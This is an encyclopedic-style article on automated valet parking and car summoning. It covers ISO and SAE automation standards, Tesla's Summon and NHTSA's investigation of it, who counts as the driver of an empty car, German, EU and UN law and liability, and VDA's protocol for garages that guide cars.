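# Automated valet parking and car summoning: technical requirements and safety record

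## Kinds of self-parking and what an empty car must do

Self-parking means that a car moves itself into a parking space, out of one, or between a space and the person who wants it, with some or all of the driving automated. Carmakers began with features that steered while the driver sat at the wheel. Later ones let the driver get out, and in summoning and automated valet parking the car travels some distance with nobody in it. An empty car has no occupants to injure, but there is nobody inside to brake. How much that matters depends on who, if anyone, is watching from elsewhere, which differs a good deal between features with similar names.

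### Five kinds of feature

The most familiar kind of self-parking is parking assistance with a driver inside. The driver drives past the spaces, sensors measure a gap, and once the driver agrees, the car steers, accelerates, brakes and changes gear until it is parked. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets minimum requirements for these systems in ISO 20900, *Intelligent transport systems — Partially-automated parking systems (PAPS)* (2023). The driver supervises throughout and can cancel at any moment, and the car may not exceed 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h.

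ISO 20900 also covers remote parking, in which the user usually stands outside, keeps the car in sight and controls it with a key or phone. The car may move only while the user continuously authorises it, typically by holding down a button. The car must stop if the user lets go, walks too far away or loses the radio link.

Summoning moves a car farther than remote parking does. The best-known version comes from the US carmaker Tesla, whose owner's manual describes two features under the heading *Summon*. Dumb Summon rolls the car straight into or out of a space, so it is a form of remote parking. Actually Smart Summon steers the car around obstacles to the user's phone ("Come to Me") or to a pin on a map ("Go to Target"). The user holds a button in the app and stays within about 85 m of the car, or within 15 m in China. A trip ends after at most 475 m or seven and a half minutes. The electric-car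 news site InsideEVs reported a speed limit of 6 mph (10 km/h) in an early test of Actually Smart Summon. An accessory seller's blog post, BASENOR's *Tesla Smart Summon Drives Driverlessly on a Road to Pick Up Owner* (2026), puts the limit at 8 mph (13 km/h) on cars with newer hardware since an update in May 2026.

For parking along a remembered route, the driver first takes the car once along a fixed path, such as from the street to a garage behind the house, and the car records it. On later visits, the car repeats the path while the driver supervises from the driver's seat or, in some versions, from outside.

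In automated valet parking (AVP), a user hands the car to a service provider, which has it driven automatically within a prescribed part of a car park. The standard for such services is ISO 23374-1, *Intelligent transport systems — Automated valet parking systems (AVPS)* (2023). It does not apply if the user puts the car into driverless operation directly, however capable the car is. *Automated Valet Parking*, from the German car industry association VDA, sets out a detailed protocol for garages whose own equipment guides the car. The protocol allows speeds of up to 10 km/h.

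| Kind | Who supervises | From where | Distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking assistance | Driver | Driver's seat | Into one space | 10 km/h |
| Remote parking | User | In sight of the car | Into or out of one space | 10 km/h; 1 km/h for Dumb Summon in China |
| Summoning (Tesla, US) | User | Within about 85 m, in sight of the car | Up to 475 m | 10 km/h, or 13 km/h on newer cars |
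| Remembered route | Driver | Driver's seat, or nearby in some versions | Length of the recorded route | Low; varies by maker |
| Automated valet parking | Operator's system, with staff on call | Control room or on site | Anywhere in the operator's zone | 10 km/h under VDA's protocol |

### Levels, conditions and traffic

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines six levels of driving automation, 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while a human driver watches for hazards and intervenes when needed. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions, including detecting and responding to hazards. If something fails, the system brings the car to a stable stop without human help.

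Neither definition depends on whether anybody is in the car. In one of SAE International's examples of Level 2, the driver stands outside, holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks, and releases the button to stop the car if a dog wanders into the path. Tesla calls Summon a supervised feature and tells users to monitor the car continually, so by the same reasoning a summoned car is Level 2 even when it is empty and 80 m away. AVP is Level 4, and so is a car that its owner sends off alone to find a space, though ISO would not call that AVP because no service provider has taken charge.

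An SAE automation level describes what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. SAE International says that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, and that a higher level does not mean a better product. Someone driving with a Level 2 feature remains the driver even if they stop paying attention.

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, the places and circumstances in which a system is designed to work. For an AVP garage, VDA recommends lighting above 20 lux and requires wireless coverage without blind spots. Tesla intends Summon for private car parks and driveways, and warns that it may fail on unpaved ground or slopes steeper than 20%. A Level 4 system has to detect for itself when it is about to leave its domain. With Summon, the user has to make much of that judgement. Tesla disables Actually Smart Summon on public roads, but the user has to decide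 whether a car park is "familiar and predictable" enough.

AVP operating conditions differ most in who else may be present. In mixed traffic, automated cars share the space with pedestrians and ordinary cars. In exclusive traffic, the operator keeps everyone else out, which according to VDA requires gates that admit only cars with a valid booking in progress, barriers along the outer edge, and a floor free of anything larger than a golf ball that could damage a car. Drop-off and pick-up areas still become mixed traffic while people get in and out, so the operator needs a way to prevent a car from starting while anyone is standing there.

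### One trip, and the tasks in it

A traveller using AVP at an airport books a space, drives to the drop-off area, gets out and taps a phone app. Authority over the car then passes to the operator, which has already checked that her model suits the garage. Under ISO's rules, the traveller and the operator never hold authority at the same time. The handover opens a session, which lasts until she gets the car back. The car flashes its indicators as part of identification, then starts its first "mission", the drive to a space. At Stuttgart Airport, where Mercedes-Benz (2022) and the supplier Bosch won approval for such a service, that drive can include ramps between storeys. If sensors in the building detect an obstacle, the car stops until the way is clear.

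Once parked, the car shuts down most of its electronics, perhaps for weeks. When the traveller asks for it, the carmaker's server wakes it. The car then drives a second mission to the pick-up area, where the traveller takes back authority and the session ends. The operator can add missions in between, such as a trip to a charging point.

A computing paper, *mAPN* (2022), divides the work of a self-parking system into perception, planning and control. Perception includes detecting obstacles, from kerb-height objects to cyclists, and localisation, which is working out the car's position. The system can do this using a fixed reference frame, nearby landmarks or odometry, which adds up the car's movements since the last known point.

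ISO distinguishes three layers of planning: the route (which way through the building), the path (the exact line, given the car's size and turning circle) and the trajectory (the path with times and speeds). *A Multi-Heuristic Search-based Motion Planning for Automated Parking* (2023) describes the core problem as using a two-dimensional map of obstacles to find a collision-free way from start to goal in real time, or to report that none exists. This is difficult because a car cannot slide sideways, so reaching a space half a metre to the left may take several movements back and forth.

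Control turns the plan into steering, drive and braking. The steering geometry is simple at parking speeds. VDA calculates the steering angle in radians by multiplying the path's curvature by the wheelbase. A car with a 2.9 m wheelbase therefore needs a steering angle of about 0.48 radians, or 28 degrees, to follow a circle of 6 m radius.

An empty car must also stop safely and stay stopped. ISO distinguishes a pause, after which the system can resume by itself, from an emergency stop, after which a human must confirm that it may continue. When a mission ends, VDA requires the car to stay in place without power on a slope of up to 17%, usually by using the parking brake or the gearbox's "P" position.

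Finally, the system needs a way to call for help. In VDA's example, two automated cars meet nose to nose at a bottleneck created by an unexpected object. A remote operator can assign one of them a new route, or tell a car to pause or proceed, but does not steer. Summoning has no control room, so the user, holding the phone, watches for hazards the car may miss and decides when to stop it.

### What low speed changes

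Driving slowly reduces both the energy of a collision and the distance needed to stop. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a two-tonne car carries about 8 kilojoules at 10 km/h and 25 times as much at 50 km/h. VDA's guideline maximum for braking distance from 10 km/h, on level ground with good grip, is 1.49 m, including the 0.69 m the car covers in the quarter-second before the brakes take hold. From 5 km/h, the maximum is 0.65 m. Both distances exclude the time needed to detect the obstacle and send the brake signal. Stopping is nearly always an acceptable response to trouble in a car park, unlike on a motorway.

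A slow car can still harm somebody lying on the floor. ISO's test programme includes six scenes with an infant: in a parking space, near a ramp, behind a curve, and in front of, beside or partly underneath a parked car. Parked cars and pillars hide people until the moving car is very close, and a short braking distance helps little if the sensors first detect the child half a metre away.

Space is tight too. For most cars, the parallel gap that ISO uses for parking assistance is only a quarter longer than the car, or 6 m for a 4.8 m car. Operators would like to park cars even closer together, and *New International Standard published for “Automated Valet Parking Systems” Formulated by Japan* (2023), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), lists closer parking among the expected benefits of AVP. Smaller gaps leave less room for error in the car's estimate of its own position, which is hard to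 make in garages because concrete blocks satellite signals. Tesla lists missing GPS data among the conditions in which Summon is unlikely to work as intended. A detailed map would help, but *Automated Parking Planning with Vision-Based BEV Approach* (2024) notes that high-precision maps are often too expensive.

Ramps add slopes and blind crests. Tesla cuts Summon's speed to 5 km/h on gradients above 10%, and ISO's AVP tests include straight and spiral ramps.

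An empty car must also deal with other drivers, who reverse without warning, wait in the aisle for a space and settle who goes first with a wave. ISO has test scenes for giving way in a two-way aisle, for a blocked junction and for a car that backs towards the automated one, but an empty car has no driver to exchange waves with. In their Stuttgart museum pilot, Bosch and Mercedes-Benz's parent company Daimler tried turquoise lights to tell passers-by that a car was driving itself, according to Mercedes-Benz's *World first* (2019). The lights don't show which way the car is about to go.

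### A short chronology

- November 2007: driverless research cars have to park as part of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition.
- 2015: Bosch and Daimler begin work on driverless parking. They show it publicly at the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Stuttgart in 2017 and open it to visitors, with safety staff, in 2018.
- January 2016: Tesla releases Summon, which moves a car straight in or out of a space.
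- July 2019: Mercedes-Benz announces a permit to run the museum service without safety staff.
- September 2019: Tesla releases Smart Summon, which can steer through a car park to its user.
- 30 November 2022: Mercedes-Benz announces federal approval for commercial use in Stuttgart Airport's P6 garage.
- 13 July 2023: ISO publishes ISO 23374-1, which Japan had proposed in April 2017.
- September 2024: Actually Smart Summon arrives, with longer range and live camera views. US regulators open an investigation in January 2025, as reported by Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla feature that allows drivers to summon parked cars using their phones*.
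- 2026: Tesla offers Dumb Summon and Actually Smart Summon. Several other makers, BMW and Hyundai among them, sell remote parking. AVP needs a participating garage as well as a suitable car.

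## Who counts as the driver of an empty car, and what the law requires

The person at the wheel normally controls the car, watches for hazards and is responsible for any crash. When the car is empty, these roles can fall to three different parties, one of which may be a company. Summoning and AVP divide the roles differently, and the law does not always follow either division.

### The phone user or the operator

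Tesla treats the person holding the phone as the driver when Summon is in use. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Actually Smart Summon from January 2025 to April 2026. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), Tesla classes the feature as a short-distance Level 2 system, which the user controls from a phone in car parks and on private property. Level 2 needs a human supervisor, and because nobody is in the car, that has to be the user. Tesla's classification therefore depends on someone standing in a car park with a phone being able to supervise the car.

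AVP needs no such claim, because an organisation takes over the car. The organisation receives what ISO calls "authority", defined as the "rights and ability to perform certain tasks on the subject vehicle". A booking gives the operator the right to move a car, but the operator also needs a working link to be able to move it. A hacker might have the ability without the right.

ISO divides the operator's work between two roles. A system operator monitors the cars remotely, dispatches them and helps when one gets stuck. A facility manager handles tasks that must be done on site, such as clearing a fallen box from an aisle. Neither drives the car, and neither does the customer, whom ISO calls the "user". SAE International uses that word for a human with a role in the driving, so ISO adds a note that it means only the person receiving the service. That person may own the car or use it through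 a car-sharing scheme.

The driver hands over control at a definite moment. According to Bosch's announcement of the approval, the parking system at Stuttgart Airport first checks that the route to the booked space is clear and that the other technical conditions are met. Once those checks pass, the app tells the driver that the building's equipment has taken control, and she can leave.

ISO excludes cars that a user puts into driverless operation directly, so the same car making the same trip to the same space counts as AVP if an operator sends it but not if its owner does. The exclusion makes sense because much of the standard consists of duties that somebody has to carry out: checking that a car suits the garage, stopping cars on command, giving remote assistance, and maintaining the lighting and other conditions in the building. If an owner taps "park" and walks off, nobody has taken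 on those duties.

### Can someone with a phone supervise a car?

The case for treating the phone user as supervisor depends on her watching the car, being able to see the danger, noticing it in time, and being able to stop the car with her command. Because all four conditions must hold at once, supervision can be less reliable than any one of them. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 81% of the time. The other 19% is not a crash rate, because a lapse matters only when the car has also missed the hazard.

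Hazards are hard to see from outside the car, because a person 50 m away sees one side and the car hides the other. NHTSA found that incidents happened when users did not have a complete 360-degree view in the app and could not tell whether the car was about to hit something as it reversed near an obstacle or kerb. The cars most often struck parking gates, adjacent parked cars and short bollards. Tesla addresses this by requiring the user to keep the car in sight and by providing live pictures from its cameras. A camera may well show a low bollard better than the view from the driver's seat would, but the user cannot watch the screen and the car park at the same time.

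Users have the least time to react at the start of a trip. According to NHTSA, the impacts typically came early in a session, when a car is still in its space with neighbours close on either side. Even at 5 km/h a car covers 1.4 m every second, and a user can easily take that long to notice a hazard, decide to stop and lift a thumb. Because the speeds are low and the car has its own obstacle detection, makers can fairly call the user only a second line of defence, but that leaves the user to catch the obstacles that the sensors missed, at short range and without warning.

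The stop command is the best-supported part of the argument. In remote parking, the car stops if the user releases the button or the radio link is lost, and Summon also requires the user to hold a button. The design is sound, but calculations of stopping distance should include the delay between releasing the button and braking.

A thumb on the button proves that somebody is there, but it does not show where they are looking. NHTSA describes two crashes in snowy car parks where cars drove into parked vehicles with snow partly or fully covering their forward cameras. The blocked lens was visible in the app, but neither user commanded a stop. In a third case, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and again the user did not intervene. These users may have been looking elsewhere, or they may equally have been watching the screen and expecting the car to cope.

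The usual answer is SAE International's rule that an inattentive Level 2 user is still the driver. The rule establishes who had the driver's duty but doesn't ensure that anyone performs it, although people often read "Level 2" as though it did both.

Tesla can also point out that incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions, and that NHTSA had no reports of injuries. But those results reflect slow cars, sensors and users together, so they don't show how much the users contributed. Tesla's own repairs are better evidence on that question. During the investigation, it sent out six over-the-air updates. As NHTSA summarises them, all six improved the car's own perception, four by better detecting blocked cameras and two by better perceiving gates and other objects. Tesla thus responded to failures of supervision by making the car depend less on it.

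### Three cases that strain the categories

In November 2026, security footage from a parking structure in Anhui Province, China, showed an apparently empty Avatr electric car reversing into a space, pulling out and trying again. It did this 868 times in one night, according to Stumpf's *An Empty EV Tried To Park Itself 868 Times In One Night*. More videos of such cars followed, all with driver-assistance software from the Chinese technology company Huawei.

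Until 13 November, Huawei had been running a contest that awarded points for using its features. One of the eight categories, "Parking Elite", counted uses of automatic and remote parking, and the top 100 drivers were to win credit for in-app purchases and discounts. One driver claimed to have completed 1,000 parking sessions in a day. Stumpf calls the contest a plausible explanation for what the Anhui car did that night, but nobody has established the cause.

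Huawei's system is classed as driver assistance, so a human must supervise it. That classification depends on what the maker designed, however the owner uses it. The system was not AVP because there was no service provider. On paper, the car therefore had a human supervisor all night, though that person may have been asleep at home. The case undermines the assumption that people will generally supervise a car because they are required to. If the contest theory is right, the supervisor even had an incentive to stay away, because supervising meant standing in a garage for 868 parking manoeuvres. The parking would have stopped much sooner if the system had required someone to hold down a button.

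In Kia's trial in South Korea, a human drives the empty car from a remote station. TechRadar's *Kia has launched a car-sharing trial using remote vehicle operation*, published in October 2026, describes electric PV5 vans in the Pangyo Techno Valley district. An operator drives the van to the customer and, when the customer has finished with it, back to the depot for charging and servicing. Kia runs the trial with the car-sharing company Socar, the telecoms company KT and the start-up SUM. The van has a driver in the ordinary sense, though not on board, even though TechRadar's headline calls this "self-driving tech". The remote operator does more than a Summon user, who can only watch and stop the car, and more than an AVP operator's staff, who may send a new route but do not steer. The radio link also matters more than in AVP, because losing it leaves the van without a driver, while an AVP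 car may lose only the staff's help.

When a robot carries a car, the question of who is driving the car no longer arises. In October 2026 Hyundai Motor Group demonstrated robots that lift and carry cars at an apartment complex in Siheung, near Seoul. Jung (2026), in *Hyundai puts parking robots in driver's seat*, reports that the pilot covers more than 50 spaces and that residents call for their cars from a wall panel at home. The robots can also move double-parked cars. Although this looks like valet parking to the resident, ISO 23374-1 deals with cars whose own automated driving system works with the garage, and a carried car needs no such system, just as a car on a tow truck needs none. Whoever runs the robots is moving freight, so the relevant rules are those for machinery in residential buildings. According to Jung, the group is exploring regulatory changes to support wider use.

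The Huawei car counts as supervised even though nobody was watching it. The resident's car in Siheung moves under close control but has no driver. How an empty car moves is therefore a poor guide to who is responsible for it, which is one reason legislators have had to decide who is.

### Germany: a driverless law written with shuttles in mind

Germany and France were the first European countries to legislate for Level 4, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Germany did so in two steps, both through its Road Traffic Act.

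The first step, in 2017, covered Level 3, at which the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. Section 1a of the Act, as printed in Haufe's *§§ 1*, treats anyone who activates such a function and uses it to control the car as the driver, even if they are not steering by hand. The section does not cover Level 2 systems such as Summon. Still, if a person who may look away is the driver, it is hard to see why a person who must keep watching would not be.

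The second step, taken in July 2021, allows cars to drive without a driver in areas the authorities have approved. The law replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", who oversees the car from elsewhere. Under the central provision, quoted by Fischer (2025) of the German Aerospace Center's transport institute, a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a minimal-risk state and suggest possible manoeuvres to the supervisor. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre, which the car then carries out. This is similar to remote assistance in AVP but very different from Kia's remote driving, which Germany regulated separately in an ordinance of July 2025.

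The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires two permissions before a driverless car may operate in public road space.

The manufacturer obtains an operating permit for the car from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). The application includes an operating manual, concepts for functional safety and IT security, and a catalogue of test scenarios. The car must recognise road users, bystanders, animals and objects, predict what they will do and choose a suitable manoeuvre.

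The second permission is for the operating area. The car's keeper, the person or company that runs it, must map the area and get it approved by the authority responsible under state law. The keeper must also show that the automated driving can be switched off at any time. Both the keeper and the technical supervisor must submit a criminal-record certificate and driving-licence information. The authority then checks that the car can handle the area and will not endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does.

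These requirements suit a bus company with a fixed route but are a poor fit for a family with an S-Class. The cost estimate in the 2021 bill, as printed by the Bundestag, assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future. While the law was still in draft, the car industry association VDA (2021) objected that duties designed for shuttles could not sensibly apply to privately owned "dual-mode" cars, which people drive themselves most of the time. According to VDA, the transport ministry had named a separate provision, section 1h, as the legal basis for AVP in these cars. Under the ordinance, section 1h covers functions activated after the car has been approved, and the KBA sets the technical requirements.

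Researchers still find parts of the general regime awkward. Fischer says that reliably distinguishing people from objects still takes a great deal of technical effort, and proposes that the rules allow approaches that depend on speed. This idea suits parking well, because a car that travels at 10 km/h and stops for every obstacle has less need to identify what each one is.

The KBA's approval for Stuttgart Airport in November 2022 applied the 2021 law to a garage for the first time. Two months later Germany explained the approval to a UN working party on automated vehicles, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Valet Parking (AVP)* (2023). The national requirements covered the whole system, including the equipment in the building, and the applicant was responsible for all of it. The garage used its own communications network rather than the public one. Denmark's expert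 asked what would happen if a competitor installed a similar system in the same place, and whether the two might interfere. Germany's expert had no experience of that to report.

The German government's bill to amend the Road Traffic Act, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would let an EU type-approval substitute for the German operating permit. The keeper would still need an approved area. The Bundestag passed the bill, with changes, on 26 March 2026 (Bundestag, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The upper house approved it on 8 May, according to the think tank Agora Verkehrswende (2026).

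### The EU: from 1,500 cars a year to mass production

Under EU type-approval, an authority examines one type of car, and the maker can then sell every matching car throughout the EU. Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed this for fully automated vehicles since 2022, but only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. That limit made approval hardly worthwhile for a valet feature in an ordinary family car.

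Two measures in 2026 lifted the limit for AVP. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements specific to AVP. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) dates the removal of the limit to 24 March, when these requirements took effect. But makers could not apply for approval of unlimited numbers of vehicles with AVP until June, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added AVP to the EU's general list of approval requirements. The UK Government noted in a memorandum on the change that fitting AVP is optional.

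The EU uses the term "automated valet parking" more broadly than ISO. The European Commission defines it as an automated driving feature for parking within an operational design domain, with or without equipment in the building. The definition does not mention a service provider, so it could cover a car that an owner sends off alone to find a space, a case ISO leaves out. The EU rules require the operating manual to define every role needed for safe operation, name the people responsible and set out what they do if something unexpected happens.

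The car manufacturer remains solely responsible for compliance with the AVP requirements, even if another company deploys or operates the system. If the car needs information from a garage's sensors, that information must be available, compatible and secure throughout the trip. The manufacturer therefore cannot shift responsibility to the garage operator or the camera supplier when it answers to the approval authority.

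The performance requirements do not allow AVP to rely on a human to prevent a collision. The system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The maximum speed is 30 km/h, three times the limit in VDA's protocol, but the manufacturer must set a maximum that suits the particular car park. The unconditional duty to avoid collisions should keep that maximum well below 30 km/h in most garages, because the car must be able to stop for anything hidden behind a pillar.

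People can still override or deactivate the system, and separate approval tests cover doing this from outside and from inside the moving car. If the maker has not designed the feature for use with occupants, the car may drive only when no person or animal is in it. This requires more than asking the customer whether everyone has got out.

EU approval does not entitle an automated vehicle to operate in every car park, because the European Commission's 2022 regulation leaves member states the right to regulate how such vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic. National rules can also be stricter. Austria's rule for testing automated parking services, published by gesetzefinden.at, limits the speed to 10 km/h and restricts tests to a predefined site. Under that rule, all driving tasks pass to the system as soon as the driver activates it.

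### UN regulations

Carmakers in Europe and many other countries follow regulations drawn up at the UN Economic Commission for Europe. Regulation 79 covers steering, including remote-controlled parking. Its 2017 revision allowed the driver to stand no more than 6 m from the car. The argument that the driver is supervising the car is far easier to defend at that distance than at 85 m, since someone so close can usually walk round the car and look.

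GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) lists a proposal to let the driver slow or stop a remote parking manoeuvre sooner than the system intends. The proposal, which reached formal review at the end of 2025, would also extend the steering rules to automated vehicles without manual controls.

In June 2026 the UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted common safety requirements and a shared method for validating automated vehicles. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls these the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 covers passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the procedure in the United Nations' notice to governments (2026), it takes effect on its stated date in every member country that has not objected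 or opted out. Global Technical Regulation 26 reaches drivers in Canada through the country's own standards, which the lawyers Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect Canada to update in the coming years, in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that studies and industry bodies see the lack of harmonised international rules as the biggest obstacle to selling Level 3 and Level 4 cars, because Germany alone is too small a market.

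### The United States and China

In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and don't need government approval before sale. NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a defect. States govern licensing, traffic rules and most claims for damages, so a federal view of who is driving would not by itself decide a lawsuit.

In its summary on Summon, NHTSA does not give its own view of who counts as the driver. It reports that Tesla classifies the feature as Level 2, and it attributes the incidents to "the system or person using the app" without dividing the blame. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but added that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

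Tesla sets tighter limits on distance and speed for its users in China. Huawei's parking features are driver assistance, so a human must supervise them in China too. Stumpf mentions no collision or penalty for any of the cars that carried out parking maneuvers at night.

### Private land, car parks and roads

How the law applies depends heavily on where the car is. Self-parking happens mostly on privately owned land that the public uses freely, which doesn't fit the idea of either a road or a private yard.

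| Rules | Land closed to the public | Car park open to customers | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ordinance on driverless cars | Does not apply | KBA approved the Stuttgart Airport service under the 2021 law | Operating permit and approved area required |
| EU type-approval for AVP | Covers the car, within the parking areas its maker specifies | The same | Not designed for ordinary road travel |
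| Tesla's terms for Summon in the US | Permitted | Permitted | Tesla disables Actually Smart Summon |

Unlike the other two rows, the last consists of a manufacturer's instructions, which the user has to apply. Someone who summons a car through a busy supermarket car park complies with Tesla's terms if she judges the place "familiar and predictable". For the Stuttgart garage, engineers and officials made the corresponding judgement before the first customer arrived.

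### Who pays for the damage

Germany has the clearest rule. The keeper of a car is liable for damage it causes, even if the keeper was not at fault, and this does not depend on who holds the phone or on the operator's authority. The driver is also liable unless they show that they were not at fault. Compulsory insurance covers both. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste stress that the legislature kept the keeper's strict liability for automated driving to avoid a gap in protection for victims.

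Suppose a traveller hands over her car at Stuttgart Airport, boards her flight, and the empty car knocks somebody down on a ramp. She has no authority over the car in ISO's sense and could not have stopped it. The injured person could probably still claim from her insurer, because lending a car or leaving it with a valet for a few days does not normally make somebody else its keeper. This can feel odd to the traveller, but it helps the victim, who need not work out whether a camera in the ceiling or a brake in the car caused the accident.

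Her insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, the garage operator or a supplier, but the law on this is unsettled. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste count dividing responsibility between insurers and manufacturers among the main difficulties for wider use, along with fitting the liability rules to the EU's new law on AI. The EU's AVP rules make the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance with the technical requirements, but that does not settle liability for an accident, because a car can meet all the requirements and still be in one. A reformed EU directive on product liability, which treats software as a product, should make some claims against manufacturers easier. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

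In Germany, the person who summons a car by phone is plausibly its driver and so has to show that she was not at fault. That will be difficult if she was looking at her messages when the car hit the bollard. She has a much better case if she was watching carefully and the app never showed her the bollard, and NHTSA's findings about incomplete camera views would support it.

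## Sensors in the car or in the building: three ways to divide the work

A car with good sensors can detect obstacles, work out its position, plan a path and control its motion by itself. A garage with enough cameras can do the first three jobs for any car that accepts its commands. The choice between the two determines who pays for the sensors, and whether a single fault stops one car or every car in the building.

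### The three types

ISO sorts automated valet parking (AVP) systems by how they divide the driving work between the car and the building. In Type 1 the car does most of it, in Type 2 equipment in the building does most of it, and in Type 3 the car and that equipment share it.

| Task | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting obstacles | Car | Building | Shared; depends on the design |
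| Localising the car | Car | Building | Shared; depends on the design |
| Planning the path | Car | Building | Shared; depends on the design |
| Controlling motion | Car | Car, on the building's instructions | Car, with or without instructions |

Even a Type 1 car gets some help from the garage. ISO describes markers that a garage can put up for the car's sensors to read, and the operator still has to dispatch cars and be able to stop them.

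VDA's *Automated Valet Parking Systems*, the March 2023 specification for Type 2, makes the car responsible for turning instructions into steering and braking, holding a steady speed on slopes of up to 17%, and monitoring its own components for faults. It does not require the car to detect obstacles, so in principle a Type 2 car could have no cameras.

Type 3 covers the widest range of designs. Cameras in the building might cover the blind corners while the car handles anything near its bumpers. Or the car and the building might both check for the same obstacles, with the car stopping if either detects one. The second design needs more equipment but gives some protection when one side misses something.

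### A Type 2 session, step by step

The customer has to book first. The operator's and the carmaker's servers check that the garage has room and that the car is suitable. They check suitability by type of car. Each type has an identifier, which the garage uses to look up the wheelbase, overhangs and braking distance. The car must have two axles with two tyres each, and nothing may change its listed outline, so a car with a bicycle carrier is ruled out.

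The customer also agrees that the operator may drive the car and switch it off. She can separately allow staff to get in and drive it manually if the automation fails, or allow a courier to open the boot. If she won't let staff in, VDA requires the operator to have another way to move the car in case it gets stuck on a ramp.

For each trip, the carmaker's server wakes the car, usually over the mobile network, and sends it a randomly generated trip number and the details of the garage's network. The servers have already picked the newest protocol version that both the car and the garage support.

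The car joins the garage's Wi-Fi or uses a mobile network, then opens two encrypted channels. One is for messages that must arrive, and the other is for messages such as the car's position, where only the latest matters and resending an old one would waste time. On Wi-Fi, the car has to switch access points as it moves. The garage's software has the planned route, so it can order the switch at a suitable moment instead of leaving the car to search for a stronger signal.

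The garage now has a radio link to a car and a camera image of a car, but it must check that they are the same car to avoid sending driving commands to the wrong one. It sends a number, which the car converts into a code of 8 to 20 bits and flashes on its indicators. A left flash means 0 and a right flash means 1. Between bits, both indicators go off (or both come on) so that a camera can distinguish two identical bits in a row.

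VDA recommends holding each state of the flashed code for 200 milliseconds, so an 8-bit code takes 3.4 seconds. A 20-bit code would take 8.2 seconds but has about a million possible values instead of 256. Once the garage has recognised the code, the number it encodes goes into a checksum on every safety message, so a car will reject a message intended for its neighbour. ISO also allows garages to use number-plate recognition, which identifies the car in the picture but, unlike the flashes, doesn't prove that this car is the one receiving the messages.

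The car itself must then pass several checks. It must be locked and secured against rolling, with the ignition off and the doors, windows, boot and any folding roof closed. It needs enough fuel or charge for 30 minutes or 5 km of driving. There must be no charging cable, petrol nozzle or electrically connected trailer, no critical fault, and no flat tyre if the car can detect one. The system asks the customer to fix any problem she can before the handover is complete.

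No one is allowed inside the car during the trip, but a car without suitable interior sensors can't check this. The customer has to confirm in the app that no people or animals remain. VDA also requires that the doors can be opened from the inside during the trip, except those with the child lock on. A small child left on the back seat may therefore be unable to get out, and the customer's confirmation may have been the only check that the car was empty.

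The garage then sends its first driving permission, a short-lived message that sets the limits within which the car may move. The car may start its engine or motor only after that. From then on, one chain of software, the control chain, decides where the car goes and how fast, while a separate safety chain can only let it continue, brake it as hard as possible or end the trip. The car also enforces the protocol's 10 km/h limit itself and ends the trip if it exceeds that speed, for example by rolling down a ramp.

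The car drives with dipped headlights. It ends the trip if it detects that somebody has tried a door handle, opened the bonnet, pressed a button on the key or turned the steering wheel. This is a sensible precaution against theft and people staying in the car, but it also lets any passer-by strand a car in the aisle. The operator then has to start a new trip or send someone to move it.

At the destination, the garage sends a command to finish. The car secures itself, reports this to the garage and the carmaker, disconnects and shuts down. When the customer asks for the car, the process runs again from the wake-up call. According to VDA, both the car and the garage should keep their records for at least a week after the customer gets the car back, though lawyers and data-protection experts were still discussing the period in 2023. If a customer notices a dent two weeks later, the records may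 already have been deleted.

### Three ways for a building to guide a car

VDA offers three variants of the Type 2 interface, numbered 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. They differ in how much of the steering and speed control the car does itself.

In variant 2.1, the building sends a path and the car follows it. The path is a series of points, each with a position, heading, curvature and maximum speed. The points are typically about 30 cm apart in bends and up to several metres apart on straights. The building usually sends a short stretch at a time, and each new stretch replaces the last.

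The building also sends the car its measured position at least every 100 milliseconds, to within 5 cm and 2 degrees. A measurement may be half a second old when the building transmits it, and at 10 km/h the car covers 1.4 m in that time. VDA therefore recommends that the car use its own odometry to estimate how far it has moved since the measurement. The car may stray from the path by a further 5 cm and 2 degrees, so the total error can reach about 10 cm and 4 degrees.

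If the building sends no new stretch of path, the car stops by itself at the end of the current one. It stops more precisely than the building could stop it, because its wheel sensors register movement without radio delay. If there is an obstacle, the building can send either a shortened path that ends about 4 m before it or a path that goes round it.

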